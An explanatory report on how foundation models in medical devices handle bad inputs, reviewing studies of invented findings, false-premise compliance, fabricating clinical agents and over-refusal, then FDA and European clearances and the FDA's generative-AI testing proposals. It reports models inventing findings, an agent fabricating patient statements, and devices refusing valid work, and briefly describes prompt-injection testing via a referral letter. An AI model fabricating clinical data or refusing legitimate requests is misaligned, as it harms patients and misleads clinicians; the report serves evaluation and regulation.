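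A general-purpose model can usually identify the body part in a scan. In *Visual Large Language Models in Radiology*, older models named the wrong body region or type of scan in only 4.6% of 2,520 assessments, though they invented findings in 74.4%. A pneumonia program built on such a model would probably recognise a misfiled knee X-ray, but it might still write a chest report unless its maker had set it to stop.

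The newest models have trouble combining two images that don't point to the same diagnosis. *Trick-or-Treat* (Banerjee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) paired 40 real chest X-rays with AI-generated photographs of imaginary patients. Each X-ray had one photograph with a matching sign of disease and another with a lookalike, such as ordinary acne instead of chickenpox blisters. The study counted how often a model described a clinically significant abnormality that the lookalike photograph didn't contain.

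| Model | Lookalike photograph alone | With the chest X-ray |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | 37.5% | 57.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 25% | 45% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 35% | 45% |

In one case, GPT-6 Astra correctly described pale yellow nail polish. When it was also given an X-ray showing fluid around both lungs, it described thickened, discoloured nails, which would fit a rare disease called yellow nail syndrome. Gemini's increase is only four photographs and could be due to chance. An AI judge also scored these replies.

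When the photograph and X-ray matched, adding the X-ray reduced errors. GPT-6 Astra's error rate fell from 15% of photographs to 2.5%. Using one image to interpret another is good medical practice when they agree, so developers can't simply train models to stop doing it. An input gate wouldn't help much either, because both images are clear and a patient could have both acne and pneumonia.

### An image with the finding removed

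Gurram and colleagues ran a more precise test of whether models use the image. In 219 images with a known lesion, such as a polyp or tumour, they used software to paint over the lesion with plausible tissue. As a control, they made the same edit elsewhere in the image and left the lesion intact. A model that bases its answer on the lesion should report it after the control edit but not after the erasure.

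The table gives results for six of the nine models and for two specialists, a radiologist and a gastroenterologist, who read a sample of the images without knowing which had been edited. The first column includes the control edits for the models but only unedited images for the specialists.

| Reader | Lesion present, reported it | Lesion erased, still reported it | No lesion, reported one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
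| Gemini 4 Argon | 87.4% | 41.1% | 9.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 85.6% | 52.1% | 23.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 86.3% | 53.9% | 23.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 88.6% | 58.9% | 27.8% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 88.8% | 58.9% | 30.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 86.8% | 61.6% | 27.8% |
| Two specialists | 91.7% | 44.4% | 13.9% |

The specialists seem hardly better than the models on the erased images, but some erasures may have left part of the lesion or its side effects visible. A fairer comparison uses only the 20 erasures in which the specialist did not report the finding, and the nine models still reported it on 43.3% of those. Only two specialists had finished reading, so this figure could change. Gurram and colleagues tried cautionary instructions and higher reasoning settings on three models, but neither solved the problem.

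Edited images are artificial, so the study also used pairs of ordinary frames from the same colonoscopy video, one with a polyp and one without. On 116 pairs from one hospital, Gemini 4 Argon found 71.6% of the polyps and correctly reported no polyp in 81% of the polyp-free frames. The figures for GPT-6 Astra were 55.2% and 75%. Both models therefore missed polyps and reported nonexistent ones in ordinary images.

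There is less evidence about images that are merely of poor quality. Ahmed and colleagues blurred valid images and gave them to a model they had trained to refuse. Its refusal rate rose from 22% to 75% as the blur increased. Refusals should increase with blur, but a refusal is correct only if a person would also struggle to read the image.

### Questions with a false premise

Acetaminophen and Tylenol are the same drug, so a request to explain why one is safer than the other has no true answer. In *When helpfulness backfires*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025) made such requests about 50 drugs, using names that earlier work had shown the models could match almost perfectly. GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini complied every time. Llama 3 8B complied 94% of the time, and Llama 3 70B had the lowest rate, at 58%.

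Extra instructions in the prompt helped the larger models. When the researchers added that the models could refuse, GPT-4o refused 31 of the 50 requests. When they also added an instruction to recall the facts about the drugs first, GPT-4 and GPT-4o each refused 47 and gave the right reason. Llama 3 8B also began refusing often, but mostly without explaining what was wrong.

Fine-tuning, which is further training on a small set of examples, worked even better. After fine-tuning on 300 examples, GPT-4o-mini refused all 100 illogical requests about cancer drugs that weren't in the examples, up from 12. The effect extended to non-medical mistakes, such as treating a writer and their pen name as two people. These models are now old, so their failure rates are weak evidence about current products.

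Omar and colleagues (2025) planted fabricated details in clinical vignettes and concluded that language models are highly vulnerable to them. The scoping review *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine* classed the prompts as unlike real use because they deliberately misrepresented facts. The objection is fair, but a typing error or a wrong entry copied from an old record can give a model the same false input.

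*MedRedFlag* (Sambara, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) uses real questions from a Reddit forum where verified clinicians answer patients. In each case, the clinician had corrected a false assumption in the question instead of answering it as asked. The researchers gave 100 of these questions to five models and checked whether each model corrected an assumption and whether it still answered the original question. They then repeated the test with the patient's false assumptions listed in the prompt.

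| Model | Corrected an assumption | Answered anyway | Answered anyway, given the list |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 88% | 73% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78% | 60% | 33% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50% | 74% | 39% |
| MedGemma 27B | 71% | 74% | 40% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 72% | 80% | 49% |

In one example, a 67-year-old woman who took insulin had a red, injured toe and asked how to remove a splinter. She needed urgent in-person care because foot infections are dangerous in people with diabetes. GPT-5 warned her not to remove it herself if the toe was getting worse, but then gave her steps to follow. A model can recognise a bad input and still answer it. The clinicians look perfect in this comparison only because the researchers selected questions that a clinician had redirected. Other clinicians might have answered some of them directly.

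Models challenge false claims less often when the request is worded more firmly. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi, 2026) turned about 13,000 claims, 1,945 of them about health, into requests that ranged from a neutral question to a demand for an article with citations. Models that reason before answering, including GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, failed to challenge 26–42% of the false claims, and 37–70% when the request was most demanding.

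How serious these failures seem depends on which errors one counts. Allaf and Ozcan (2026), in *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, asked five models 100 questions about orthodontics, 45 of which contained something invented, such as a nonexistent type of brace. Of the 500 replies, 89.8% contained some unsupported content, mostly unverifiable citations. Only 65 replies (13%) had an error that could change a patient's treatment, by the researchers' definition. At most, then, 29% of the 225 replies to questions with invented content had such an error.

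Different models also tended to make serious errors on the same questions. If this holds elsewhere, a second model that a manufacturer uses to check the first may accept the same false premise.

### Incomplete histories

Sambara and colleagues found that when a patient had left out too much information, clinicians on the forum often asked for more or explained why they couldn't make a prediction. Physicians who reviewed the models' replies found that the models tended to accept the patient's suggested diagnosis, such as lymphoma, without first exploring the other symptoms.

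AI agents can make up missing information. *Benchmarking large language model-based agent systems for clinical decision tasks* tested the OpenManus agent on simulated consultations. The agent invented patient statements or test results in 97% of the cases, 3.4 times per case on average. A second model blocked 532 of the 728 fabrications, but the rest affected the diagnosis in 70% of the cases. A version with added medical support and tools reduced that to 36%, which is still far too high for a medical device.

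Missing context can also make a model invent more findings when it reads an image, whereas a safe system would become more cautious with less information. In *Visual Large Language Models in Radiology*, models invented findings in 81.4% of readings with only the image and 67.4% with the patient's clinical details as well.

### Why models answer anyway

Ahmed and colleagues trace much of the problem to ordinary training. A developer shows the model an image, a question and the correct answer, and penalises the model for giving that answer a low probability. If A is the answer, Q the question and V the image, the most that a model can reduce its average penalty by using the image is:

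I(A; V | Q) = H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V)

H is the uncertainty about the answer, measured in bits. If the answer to "Is there pneumonia?" is "yes" for half the training images, the uncertainty before looking at an image is 1 bit, and a perfect reader of the images removes all of it. If the answer is "yes" for 90% of the images, the uncertainty is only 0.47 bits, so looking at the image can remove less than half as much. If the wording of the question gives the answer away, there is no uncertainty left for the image to remove.

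Ordinary training sets also lack questions with missing or mismatched images, so the model never learns what to do with them. Ahmed and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-VL-7B further on different sets of examples:

- With valid images only, the share of bad inputs it answered rose from 45% to 96%.
- With black images added, it declined every black image but still answered 92% of questions about wrong images.
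- With unanswerable questions about valid images, it still answered 77% of the bad inputs.
- With black images and both kinds of wrong image, it answered only 6%.

The model mostly learned to decline the kinds of bad input in its training examples. If developers of commercial models have been training them on blank images, that would explain why the newest ones handle grey rectangles well but do badly with images from which a lesion has been erased.

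The wording of a request also affects how models respond to bad inputs. Telling Qwen to answer directly raised the rate at which it answered them from 45% to 90%. Asadi and colleagues found that GPT-5.1, given no image, usually scored higher when it answered as if it had one than when they told it the image was missing and asked it to guess. They infer that answering as if it had an image lets the model use cues in the question that it doesn't use when guessing, though they didn't examine the model's internals.

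Models fail on false premises for a different reason, because they often have the knowledge they need. The models Chen and colleagues tested could match the drug names, and Claude Opus 4.5 still answered a third of the misguided patient questions when given a list of their false assumptions. Both groups attribute this to training that rewards helpfulness, which usually means answering the question. Sathyanathan and colleagues read 240 replies that supported false claims and found that in 57% of them the model had expressed doubt in its reasoning, which a user who saw only the final answer might miss.

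Tests that count only correct answers add to the incentive to guess rather than abstain. GPT-5.1 scored 43.9% on MedXpertQA-MM without seeing an image, while a model that properly declined every question would have scored zero. It is hard to show how much such scores have influenced developers.

### The cost of refusing more

Ahmed and colleagues measured how much over-refusal different methods caused in Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

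| Method | Bad inputs it answered | Valid inputs it refused |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No change | 45% | 2% |
| Instruction to abstain when necessary | 7% | 38% |
| Deciding first whether the image supports the question | 1% | 71% |
| Training on black and wrong images | 6% | 22% |

In the earlier example, a hospital sends 10,000 films, of which 100 are invalid. At these rates, the trained model would decline 94 invalid films and about 2,200 valid ones, so only 4% of its refusals would be correct. Most radiology departments would probably switch it off. Training still gave a better trade-off than instructions, and Ahmed and colleagues could reduce over-refusal further by adjusting the model after training, but it then answered more bad inputs.

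Chen and colleagues found a similar drawback. After fine-tuning, GPT-4o-mini complied with 15 of 20 reasonable requests and Llama 3 8B with 12. The researchers don't consider this over-refusal, because the models explained their refusals, but a doctor with a valid question would still have gone without an answer at least a quarter of the time.

*Don't `Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) reports that checking each question for false assumptions also makes models worse at answering ordinary questions, because the fact-checking step rejects assumptions it can't prove.

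A model trained on images with erased lesions can also answer "absent" too often. Gurram and colleagues trained a small model, MedScope-4B, on such images. In the main test, it reported only 9.6% of erased lesions as present and still found 84.9% of those that were there. But on images from four other collections, it was right about only 47.6% of lesion images, compared with 74.1% for Gemini 4 Argon. In another set, it answered "absent" for all 100 films of patients with a collapsed lung. Its first stage of training had included only four images of that condition, and "absent" was the correct answer to most of the questions that named it. After the researchers added films from 150 patients with a collapsed lung and 150 without, the model detected the condition in 53 of the 100 films.

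## How have devices built on foundation models reached the market?

A company can sell a device built on a foundation model without solving all of these problems if it limits what users can give the model and what the device does with the result. Aidoc did this in the United States with software that reads CT scans, and UpDoc appears to have done it with an insulin app. Prof. Valmed, a European chatbot for doctors, has looser limits because it takes questions and gives answers in ordinary text.

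### Aidoc's CT devices

The Israeli company Aidoc sells *triage* software, which alerts doctors to urgent scans so that they can read those first. In January 2026, the FDA cleared a version based on CARE, Aidoc's own foundation model. According to the company summary that FDA (2026) published with the clearance letter, the device looks for eleven conditions on CT scans of the chest, abdomen or pelvis in adults, including appendicitis, bowel obstruction and pelvic fracture. It works in four steps:

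1. The software accepts only scans whose *metadata* (the information stored with the image, such as the type of scan) match preset criteria.
2. A version of the foundation model analyses the scan. Aidoc has fine-tuned it for these conditions and locked it, so it doesn't change in use.
3. If the model suspects one of the conditions, the doctor gets an alert and a small preview image marked "Not for diagnostic use".
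4. A radiologist reads the full scan whether or not there was an alert. The software never removes a scan from the queue or moves it down.

Doctors can't ask the device questions, so it never receives one with a false premise. In early 2026, the FDA cleared a second device that works the same way for four other conditions: pneumothorax, fluid around the heart, large aortic aneurysm, and a broken or dislocated shoulder.

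| | First device | Second device |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conditions | 11 | 4 |
| Test scans | 280 per condition, 1,769 different scans in all | 280 per condition, 772 different scans in all |
| AUC | 0.974 to 1.000 | 0.989 to 0.999 |
| Share of diseased scans flagged | 94.0% to 99.3% | 94.8% to 97.8% |
| Share of other scans correctly passed | 95.7% to 99.3% | 95.9% to 99.3% |

Aidoc used existing scans from six US sites, and three senior radiologists determined the correct answers. For each condition, about half the scans showed it. The results are very good, but they treat the first device as eleven separate detectors, and a hospital gets all eleven at once. If the detectors' errors were independent, the chance of at least one false alert on a scan with none of the conditions would be:

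1 − (0.985 × 0.957 × … × 0.964) ≈ 24%

The true figure is probably lower, because one confusing scan may set off several detectors, but Aidoc's summary gives no false alert rate for whole scans. At the strictest of the four other settings Aidoc offers, the same calculation gives about 3.5%, but the device then catches only 88% to 97% of diseased scans, depending on the condition.

Both summaries contain little about unsuitable scans. The metadata check is an input gate, but Aidoc doesn't list its criteria. If the criteria match the indications, the gate should stop a child's scan or one labelled as a head scan, but a mislabelled scan could pass. Aidoc also excluded scans with an inadequate field of view from both tests. Hospitals will sometimes send such scans, and Aidoc reports no test of whether the devices detect them. The FDA's draft guidance warns about this mismatch between the scans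 used in testing and those a device receives in practice.

The summaries describe alerts only for suspected conditions. Without an alert, a radiologist may therefore be unable to tell whether the device found nothing in a scan or never analysed it. This does little harm if radiologists read every scan with equal care, but they may come to find the absence of an alert reassuring.

### How many such devices are there?

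Innolitics' *Foundation Models in AI SaMD* (2026) counted 14 FDA-authorised devices with some link to foundation models as of May 2026. Only the two Aidoc summaries used the term "foundation model", while four others disclosed related techniques. For example, Qure.ai replaced part of its chest X-ray program with a vision transformer, a type of network that many foundation models use.

The remaining eight are much less certain, because Innolitics inferred their use of foundation models from press releases, research papers or the range of conditions a product covers. One of them, Paige Prostate, dates from 2021, before its maker published its foundation model. The number could also be higher than 14, since companies don't have to use the term "foundation model".

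Aidoc introduced its CARE model gradually. The first product to use it was an existing tool for finding rib fractures, which Aidoc retrained with an added layer of pre-training. The FDA cleared it in December 2024. A tool for aortic dissection, a tear in the body's main artery, followed in May 2025. Innolitics found that the summaries for both devices mentioned only a "deep learning algorithm".

Aidoc then used the dissection tool as the predicate for both 2026 devices, so it could argue that the new devices and the old one were all built on a foundation model. Both 2026 summaries end by calling the devices tools for pulmonary embolism, a condition neither covers, so Aidoc had probably reused text from an older submission. Innolitics believes that companies deliberately choose familiar terms to make substantial equivalence easier to show. Innolitics sells advice on such submissions, so it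 should know the practice well, but it also has a reason to make the practice sound clever.

For a locked image model with a fixed list of outputs, it may not matter much whether the device is described as containing a foundation model, because the FDA can judge the finished device by its results on scans. But a reviewer who doesn't know that a device contains a foundation model has less reason to ask about the data used to train it.

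### Did the FDA clear a language model in UpDoc?

UpDoc's app helps adults with type 2 diabetes adjust their insulin. The FDA cleared it on 23 December 2025. Its Conversation Service, called the UpDoc Agent, and its Clinical Service both run on the company's servers (FDA, 2025). Patients can type or say their blood glucose readings, meals, symptoms and insulin doses, or connect a glucose meter. The table shows what decides each step.

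| Step | What decides it |
| --- | --- |
| Type of insulin, starting and maximum doses, glucose target | The clinician |
| Next dose | A fixed calculation under the clinician's plan, which by default changes the dose by no more than 20% |
| Response to a symptom listed in the plan | The plan, which may change the dose or lock the app |
| Response to any other symptom | The app locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention |

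The conversation only collects data and delivers instructions. FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* also covers changes that UpDoc may make later without a new submission. All of them must preserve "deterministic insulin dosing logic", which means the same data and plan must always produce the same dose.

Neither document uses the term "language model". But according to the law firm McGuireWoods, UpDoc announced in June 2026 that the FDA had cleared what the company called the first medical software to use patient-facing language models. Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) drew the same conclusion, though more tentatively than its title suggests. It relied partly on patents and on a 2024 news report that UpDoc used GPT-4 and Google models, and it acknowledged that UpDoc's announcement might concern a newer clearance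 that the FDA hadn't yet published.

In September, a spokesperson for the Department of Health and Human Services, which oversees the FDA, told MedTech Dive that the agency had not yet authorised any device enabled by generative AI. MedTech Dive wrote that no device on the market used the technology "in a regulated way".

According to the public record, the FDA cleared UpDoc as an insulin dose calculator with a chat and voice interface. UpDoc may well use a language model to run the conversation, so the department's statement doesn't prove that no cleared product contains one. But the FDA has published no assessment of a language model in UpDoc, and any such model doesn't choose the dose. The clearance is therefore poor evidence that the agency accepts a language model's medical judgment. The department's statement is also consistent with Aidoc's clearances, because Aidoc's devices use a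 foundation model to flag scans and don't generate text.

UpDoc did no clinical testing for its submission. It tested the software and its cybersecurity, and studied whether patients and clinicians could use it safely. The FDA found this evidence sufficient but published no figures for how accurately the app turns speech or typed messages into data.

### Prof. Valmed in Europe

Prof. Valmed is a German subscription chatbot that answers medical questions from health professionals. VDE, a German technology association that had helped with the approval, announced in April 2025 that a notified body had certified the chatbot as a Class IIb device (*Medical co-pilot*, 2025). Class IIb also includes ventilators and infusion pumps, according to heise online's *Clinical co-pilot receives first approval for Class IIb medical device*.

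The chatbot uses *retrieval-augmented generation*. It searches a database of medical guidelines and other vetted sources for relevant passages, and a language model uses them to write an answer with references. The company hasn't disclosed the model, but *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?*, a critique of the language people use about AI, identifies it as a version of GPT-4.

iatroX's *Prof. Valmed after the CE mark*, from a company with a competing product, summarises the instructions for use. The intended purpose is to give medical staff recommendations for diagnosing, treating or monitoring human diseases. Users must have medical training and must not rely on the chatbot alone. The instructions also warn that the answers come from a limited set of guidelines and that recommendations may vary between countries.

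This is a very broad purpose for Class IIb. Recommendations on human diseases would presumably cover stroke treatment, and software that guides stroke treatment is normally in Class III. The notified body may have considered it important that a trained professional must make the decision.

It is also unclear how much the chatbot Prof. Valmed should tailor its answers to a patient. Its terms of use rule out patient-specific recommendations, according to iatroX. But T-Systems, a German IT company, quotes Prof. Valmed's chief executive as saying that it incorporates medical history and patient records "into every analysis".

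*Diagnostic performance of Prof. Valmed, ChatGPT-5 Thinking, and OpenEvidence in rheumatology* (Kremer, Langballe and colleagues, 2026) points out that the chatbot accepts only text, which is the clearest technical limit on its inputs. Users cannot send it a black image or a misfiled knee X-ray. The database restricts the material used for answers, but not the questions users can ask. If a doctor asks why Tylenol is safer than acetaminophen, the database can supply accurate passages about the drug, but the language model still has to detect that the two are the same drug.

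The company has not published its certification tests. In June 2025, Kirschner, Epping and colleagues asked the chatbot 130 questions based on US neurology guidelines, four times each, for *Evaluating the First CE-Marked LLM-Based Chatbot for Evidence-Based Neurology* (2026). It answered 99 correctly, 19 inaccurately and 9 wrongly, and refused three, all about diagnosing brain death. None of the 16 other models and configurations tested had refused a question. The guidelines contained answers to the three questions, so these were over-refusals by the test's standard, although a company might reasonably decide that its chatbot shouldn't advise on diagnosing brain death. The chatbot seems to have refused because of the topic rather than its own uncertainty, and the refusals did not prevent the nine wrong answers.

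Prof. Valmed, the certified chatbot, was not clearly more accurate than its rivals. In Kirschner and colleagues' study, it did significantly better than eight of the 16 other configurations and significantly worse than one. Kremer and colleagues tested it on 60 rheumatology cases, and its first suggestion was the exact diagnosis in 23.3% of them. The figure was 26.7% for ChatGPT-5 Thinking and 35% for OpenEvidence, a free medical chatbot, but no difference between any two of the three was statistically significant. Prof. Valmed also frequently cited sources that appeared unrelated to the case, such as drug information sheets, which are little help to a doctor who is supposed to check the answer against its references.

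Both studies used valid questions with known answers. Neither tested false premises or missing patient details, which had caused other models so much trouble.

### A general model in a narrow product

In its fullest form, the approach makes the general model one component of a product with restricted inputs, fixed outputs and a safe fallback. Aidoc's devices fit this description best and Prof. Valmed fits it least.

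| | Aidoc | UpDoc | Prof. Valmed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Input | CT scans with matching metadata | Glucose readings, doses, meals and symptoms, by keypad, meter, chat or voice | Typed questions |
| Output | An alert for any listed condition | A dose or instruction from the clinician's plan | A written answer with references |
| Fallback | A radiologist reads every scan | The app locks and directs the patient to medical care | A professional checks the answer |
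| Published accuracy | For each condition | None for chat or voice | Independent tests only |

A narrow product is easier to authorise because the company can find a predicate and measure the device's errors. For companies that want to avoid a De Novo request, Innolitics recommends having the model turn conversation into structured data and leaving the clinical decision to fixed rules. Some companies keep the model out of the regulated product. According to MedTech Dive, the glucose sensor maker Dexcom added generative AI in 2024 to give users wellness recommendations and said the feature needed no FDA submission.

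Aidoc's and UpDoc's devices give up most of what makes a foundation model general. Aidoc's first device has no alert for a tumour on a CT scan, even if the underlying model could learn to recognise one. UpDoc's rule for unlisted symptoms is stricter and, taken literally, would lock out a patient who reported a blocked nose. A good nurse would ask another question first. But nurses can also guess wrong, and insulin is dangerous enough that a company has good reason to accept some unnecessary refusals.

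Fixed rules can't correct a mistake in what the software records from the conversation. Suppose a clinician's plan raises the insulin dose if the average of three morning readings is above 130. (The plan is invented, but UpDoc's summary gives 80–130 mg/dL as an example of a target range.) A patient reports 125, 120 and 115, which average 120, so the dose should stay the same. If the software records "one-fifteen" as "one-fifty", the average becomes 131.7, and the dosing logic correctly follows the plan and raises the dose. For a patient on 30 units, the default limit would allow up to 6 more, and too much insulin can make blood sugar dangerously low.

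UpDoc could prevent many such errors by showing the patient each number for confirmation. Symptoms are harder to check. A patient might say, "I was a bit shaky, but I'm fine since breakfast." Shakiness can be a sign of low blood sugar, but if the software records no symptoms, the lock never operates. Innolitics likewise says the main danger in such a design is the model extracting the wrong facts rather than inventing a dose. The FDA requires data from any new source UpDoc later connects to match manual entries exactly. It has published no comparable figure for chat or voice, where an exact match would be much harder.

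The pneumonia program would have a similar problem if its maker added a text box for the patient's history. A doctor could type "known pneumonia, left lung" for a patient whose film is clear. The output would still be yes or no, but the text might influence it, and tests on films alone wouldn't measure how much.

### Do these cases show that the existing rules work?

Digital Health Insights' *With UpDoc clearance, FDA sets path for care augmented by AI* (2026) describes UpDoc's narrow scope and preset clinical limits as the direction the FDA is heading. Supporters of the existing rules can also cite Aidoc, which put a foundation model into hospitals without a new law or even a De Novo request, and published accuracy figures for every condition.

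The rules worked for Aidoc's device only because Aidoc had removed the model's generality. That is a weak objection for triage, because a hospital that wants to find urgent scans sooner loses little if its doctors can't chat with the software. It is a stronger objection to UpDoc, which kept the free text and published nothing about how accurately the app interprets it.

A notified body certified Prof. Valmed, a device that takes free text and returns free text, under European rules that predate such chatbots. This is good evidence that the European system doesn't always require fixed outputs. But the certification tests are unpublished, so outsiders can't tell whether anyone examined how the device handles bad questions. The certification is therefore weak evidence that the European system catches unsafe answers.

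Aidoc's method could probably work for a large number of findings. Innolitics reports that Harrison.ai's chest X-ray product can detect more than 120. Testing 120 findings on 280 films each would require 33,600 comparisons between the software and the radiologists, though a company could use the same film for several findings. This would be expensive but possible, except for diseases so rare that nobody could collect 140 examples.

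Aidoc plans to extend CARE to all CT and X-ray work and is developing automated draft reports, according to Imaging Technology News (2026). A draft report can mention any finding, in any wording and with any degree of confidence, so Aidoc could no longer test its device one condition at a time. The FDA has already given an Aidoc feature that interprets chest X-rays and drafts reports *breakthrough designation*, which speeds up review but does not authorise a product. The agency is still deciding how to regulate generative devices. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reported in November that the agency had received hundreds of comments on the question.

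## How might regulators test a device that accepts open-ended inputs?

Aidoc tested its CT software one condition at a time, but a company can't do that with a device that takes any question and writes any answer. On 18 August 2026, the FDA's device centre published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper on other ways to test such devices. It contains 26 questions, and the agency took comments until 19 October. The paper is neither draft nor final guidance, and the FDA left open whether it would need new legal powers to carry out the paper's ideas.

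Many companies had expected draft guidance rather than a discussion paper, according to an alert from the law firm Covington, *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Covington thinks formal policy could take months or years. After its 2019 discussion paper on AI devices, the FDA took two years to produce an action plan and longer to produce the main guidance documents. The first companies to get generative AI devices authorised may set precedents before formal policy arrives.

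The FDA starts from the premise that test methods for software with bounded inputs and fixed outputs may not suit generative AI. According to the agency, companies have traditionally tested a representative sample of inputs and outputs, but for generative devices the range "may be too large for such testing to be practical" (quoted in Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*).

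Before an open-ended product goes on sale, its maker has no archive of the questions doctors will type into it, and doctors will probably ask different ones once they learn what it can do. The number of possible inputs can't be the whole problem, because the number of possible chest films is also astronomical, yet the maker of the pneumonia program can take last year's films from several hospitals and expect next year's to look much the same.

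### The risk grid

The FDA suggests deciding how much testing a device needs by placing each of its functions on a grid. One axis is how independently the function acts, and the other is how much harm could result if someone relied on a wrong output. The first axis has four positions, illustrated here with invented examples for a pneumonia device built on a foundation model.

| Position | Example |
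| --- | --- |
| Informs without directing action | "There is a shadow in the left lower lung." |
| Informs and directs action | "Start antibiotics today." |
| Acts under a professional's supervision | Prepares an antibiotic order for a doctor to approve |
| Acts on its own | Sends the order to the pharmacy |

On the second axis, advice to put hydrocortisone on poison ivy ranks low, while advice on whether to go to hospital with chest pain ranks high, although both are only information. Risk also varies among devices that act alone. In Crowell's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), another law firm summary, a device that prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat poses less risk than one that starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

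Several things could move a function up the grid. Patients may be less able than doctors to spot a wrong answer, and generalists less able than specialists. Hardly any user can check a measurement or a processed signal by eye. Adding "talk to your doctor" to an instruction would not make it less directive. The FDA is also considering whether to judge a chatbot by the conversations it could realistically have, since a conversation that starts with general information may end with the chatbot telling the user what to do.

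*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) compares the grid's axes with the probability and severity of harm in ISO 14971. On this view, a more independent device gets less oversight, so its errors are more likely to hurt someone. But independence affects only one of the probabilities, the chance that an error is overlooked. In the invented risk file for black images, clinicians overlooked 20% of the false reports, which led to 9 missed pneumonia cases per million studies. If the device acted alone, nobody would catch the false reports, and the figure would be 45. The figure depends just as much on how often black images arrive and how often the device reports them as normal, and neither axis includes those rates.

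A program that accepts only chest X-rays could therefore fall into the same category as one that accepts any picture with any question, provided they gave the same kind of advice. Judging a device by the conversations users might realistically have with it would partly fix this. A doctor might ask the second program to describe an X-ray and then ask whether the patient needs a chest drain, which is a much more dangerous question. The program should then have to meet the standard for the chest drain question, even if its maker had planned only for descriptions.

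Covington points out that the grid doesn't settle which functions are devices, how much evidence each region requires or how the regions correspond to Classes I to III. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce worries that sharp jumps between regions would encourage manufacturers to design around the boundaries instead of the risk. It wants objective criteria and worked examples, and argues that the grid should inform the evidence a company gathers without deciding a device's class or route to market. It also objects to treating a function as riskier just because patients use it. A tool that prepares a patient for her next appointment is less dangerous than one that changes her medication today, but she still can't check its answers as a doctor could.

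### Ten kinds of benchmark

Before a device reached any clinic, its maker would *benchmark* it by running large numbers of non-clinical tests on the finished product. Testing only the underlying model wouldn't be enough, because the maker's instructions, filters and screen design also affect the answers. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), a summary by the consultancy Innolitics, lists ten elements, from which a manufacturer would choose based on the device's use and risk.

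| Group | Element | What testers would examine |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safety | Recognising emergencies | How soon the device escalates, and whether it does so too little or too often |
| Safety | Staying within scope | Resistance to manipulation and drift; over-refusal also counts as failure |
| Safety | Calibration and deferral | False confidence about contested or outdated information |
| Clinical skill | Knowledge | Current guidelines, drug interactions, unsuitable treatments |
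| Clinical skill | Gathering information | Follow-up questions, settling on a diagnosis too early |
| Clinical skill | Working with numbers | Doses, unit conversions, implausible values |
| Clinical skill | Communication | Clarity, empathy, coercive wording, encouraging over-reliance |
| Generalisability | Robustness | Repeated runs, rewordings, order of inputs, long conversations |
| Generalisability | Subgroups | Demographics, dialects, accents, literacy |
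| Agents only | Multi-step tasks | Safe planning, noticing tool errors, pausing for a human before irreversible steps |

Innolitics' list includes only one kind of defective data, implausible values. It omits blank images, missing files and images that don't match the question, although foundation models have invented answers for all three in experiments. The item on tool errors comes closest to covering missing files, because an agent that requests a film from the archive and gets nothing back has to notice. That test wouldn't apply to a device that isn't an agent.

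A tester could include blank and mismatched images in calibration or robustness tests, but a company under commercial pressure might not. The FDA could name both kinds of image in its guidance. The tests would take little effort, because a company can generate a thousand black images in moments and make mismatched ones by shuffling films between patients.

#### Staying within scope

Testers would try to push the device beyond its label with hostile prompts, emotional appeals and long conversations that gradually change the subject. The plea from a "desperate intern" in Weissman and colleagues' experiment was one such emotional appeal. Testers would also try *prompt injection*, which means hiding an instruction in material the model will read. If a referral letter contains the words "report this film as normal", the device should treat them as part of the letter and not obey them.

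Counting over-refusal as a failure is probably the most useful detail in the list, because otherwise a device could pass by refusing nearly everything. Suppose testers give the pneumonia device 500 questions inside its label and 500 outside. A device that refuses every question gets 50% right, and so does one that answers every question, so a regulator would need to set a separate minimum score for each half. The test would also need difficult questions both inside and outside the label, since almost any model can tell a chest X-ray from a request that has nothing to do with medicine.

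This element tests whether the device stays within its label, not whether it is safe. A device labeled only for adults fails if it reads a ten-year-old's film, even if the reading is correct. But if a doctor asks it to describe the pneumonia on a clear adult film, and it describes pneumonia that isn't there, it passes because it has stayed within its scope. Another element would have to test how the device handles false premises.

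#### Calibration and deferral

A model is *calibrated* if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are correct. *Deferral* means passing a case to a clinician instead of answering.

A device can be well calibrated overall but far too confident about bad inputs. Suppose it receives 990 good films and 10 black images, and reports 90% confidence every time. It gets 900 of the good films right and invents a finding for each black image. Its overall accuracy is 90%, which matches its stated confidence, even though it was wrong about every black image. Testers would notice the problem only if they measured calibration separately for each kind of input.

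Innolitics' summary mentions contested and outdated information under this element, such as a treatment on which guidelines disagree. This problem differs from missing evidence, because a model that correctly reports that experts disagree about a drug may still fail to detect that an input image is blank.

#### Implausible values

Many drug doses depend on the patient's weight or kidney function, so a wrong number can be as dangerous as a wrong diagnosis. Ordinary code can reject an adult weight of 700 kilograms, but it can't easily catch a weight of 154 entered in pounds where the device expects kilograms, because some adults do weigh 154 kilograms. For a drug given at 1 milligram per kilogram, the device would recommend 154 milligrams for a patient who weighs about 70 kilograms and should get about 70 milligrams.

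To catch a wrong weight that is possible in general but implausible for the patient, the device has to compare it with other data, such as the patient's height or last month's weight. A useful test would therefore include errors of this kind. It should also include weights that are unusual but correct, because a device that queries every heavy patient's weight is over-refusing.

#### Rewording and repetition

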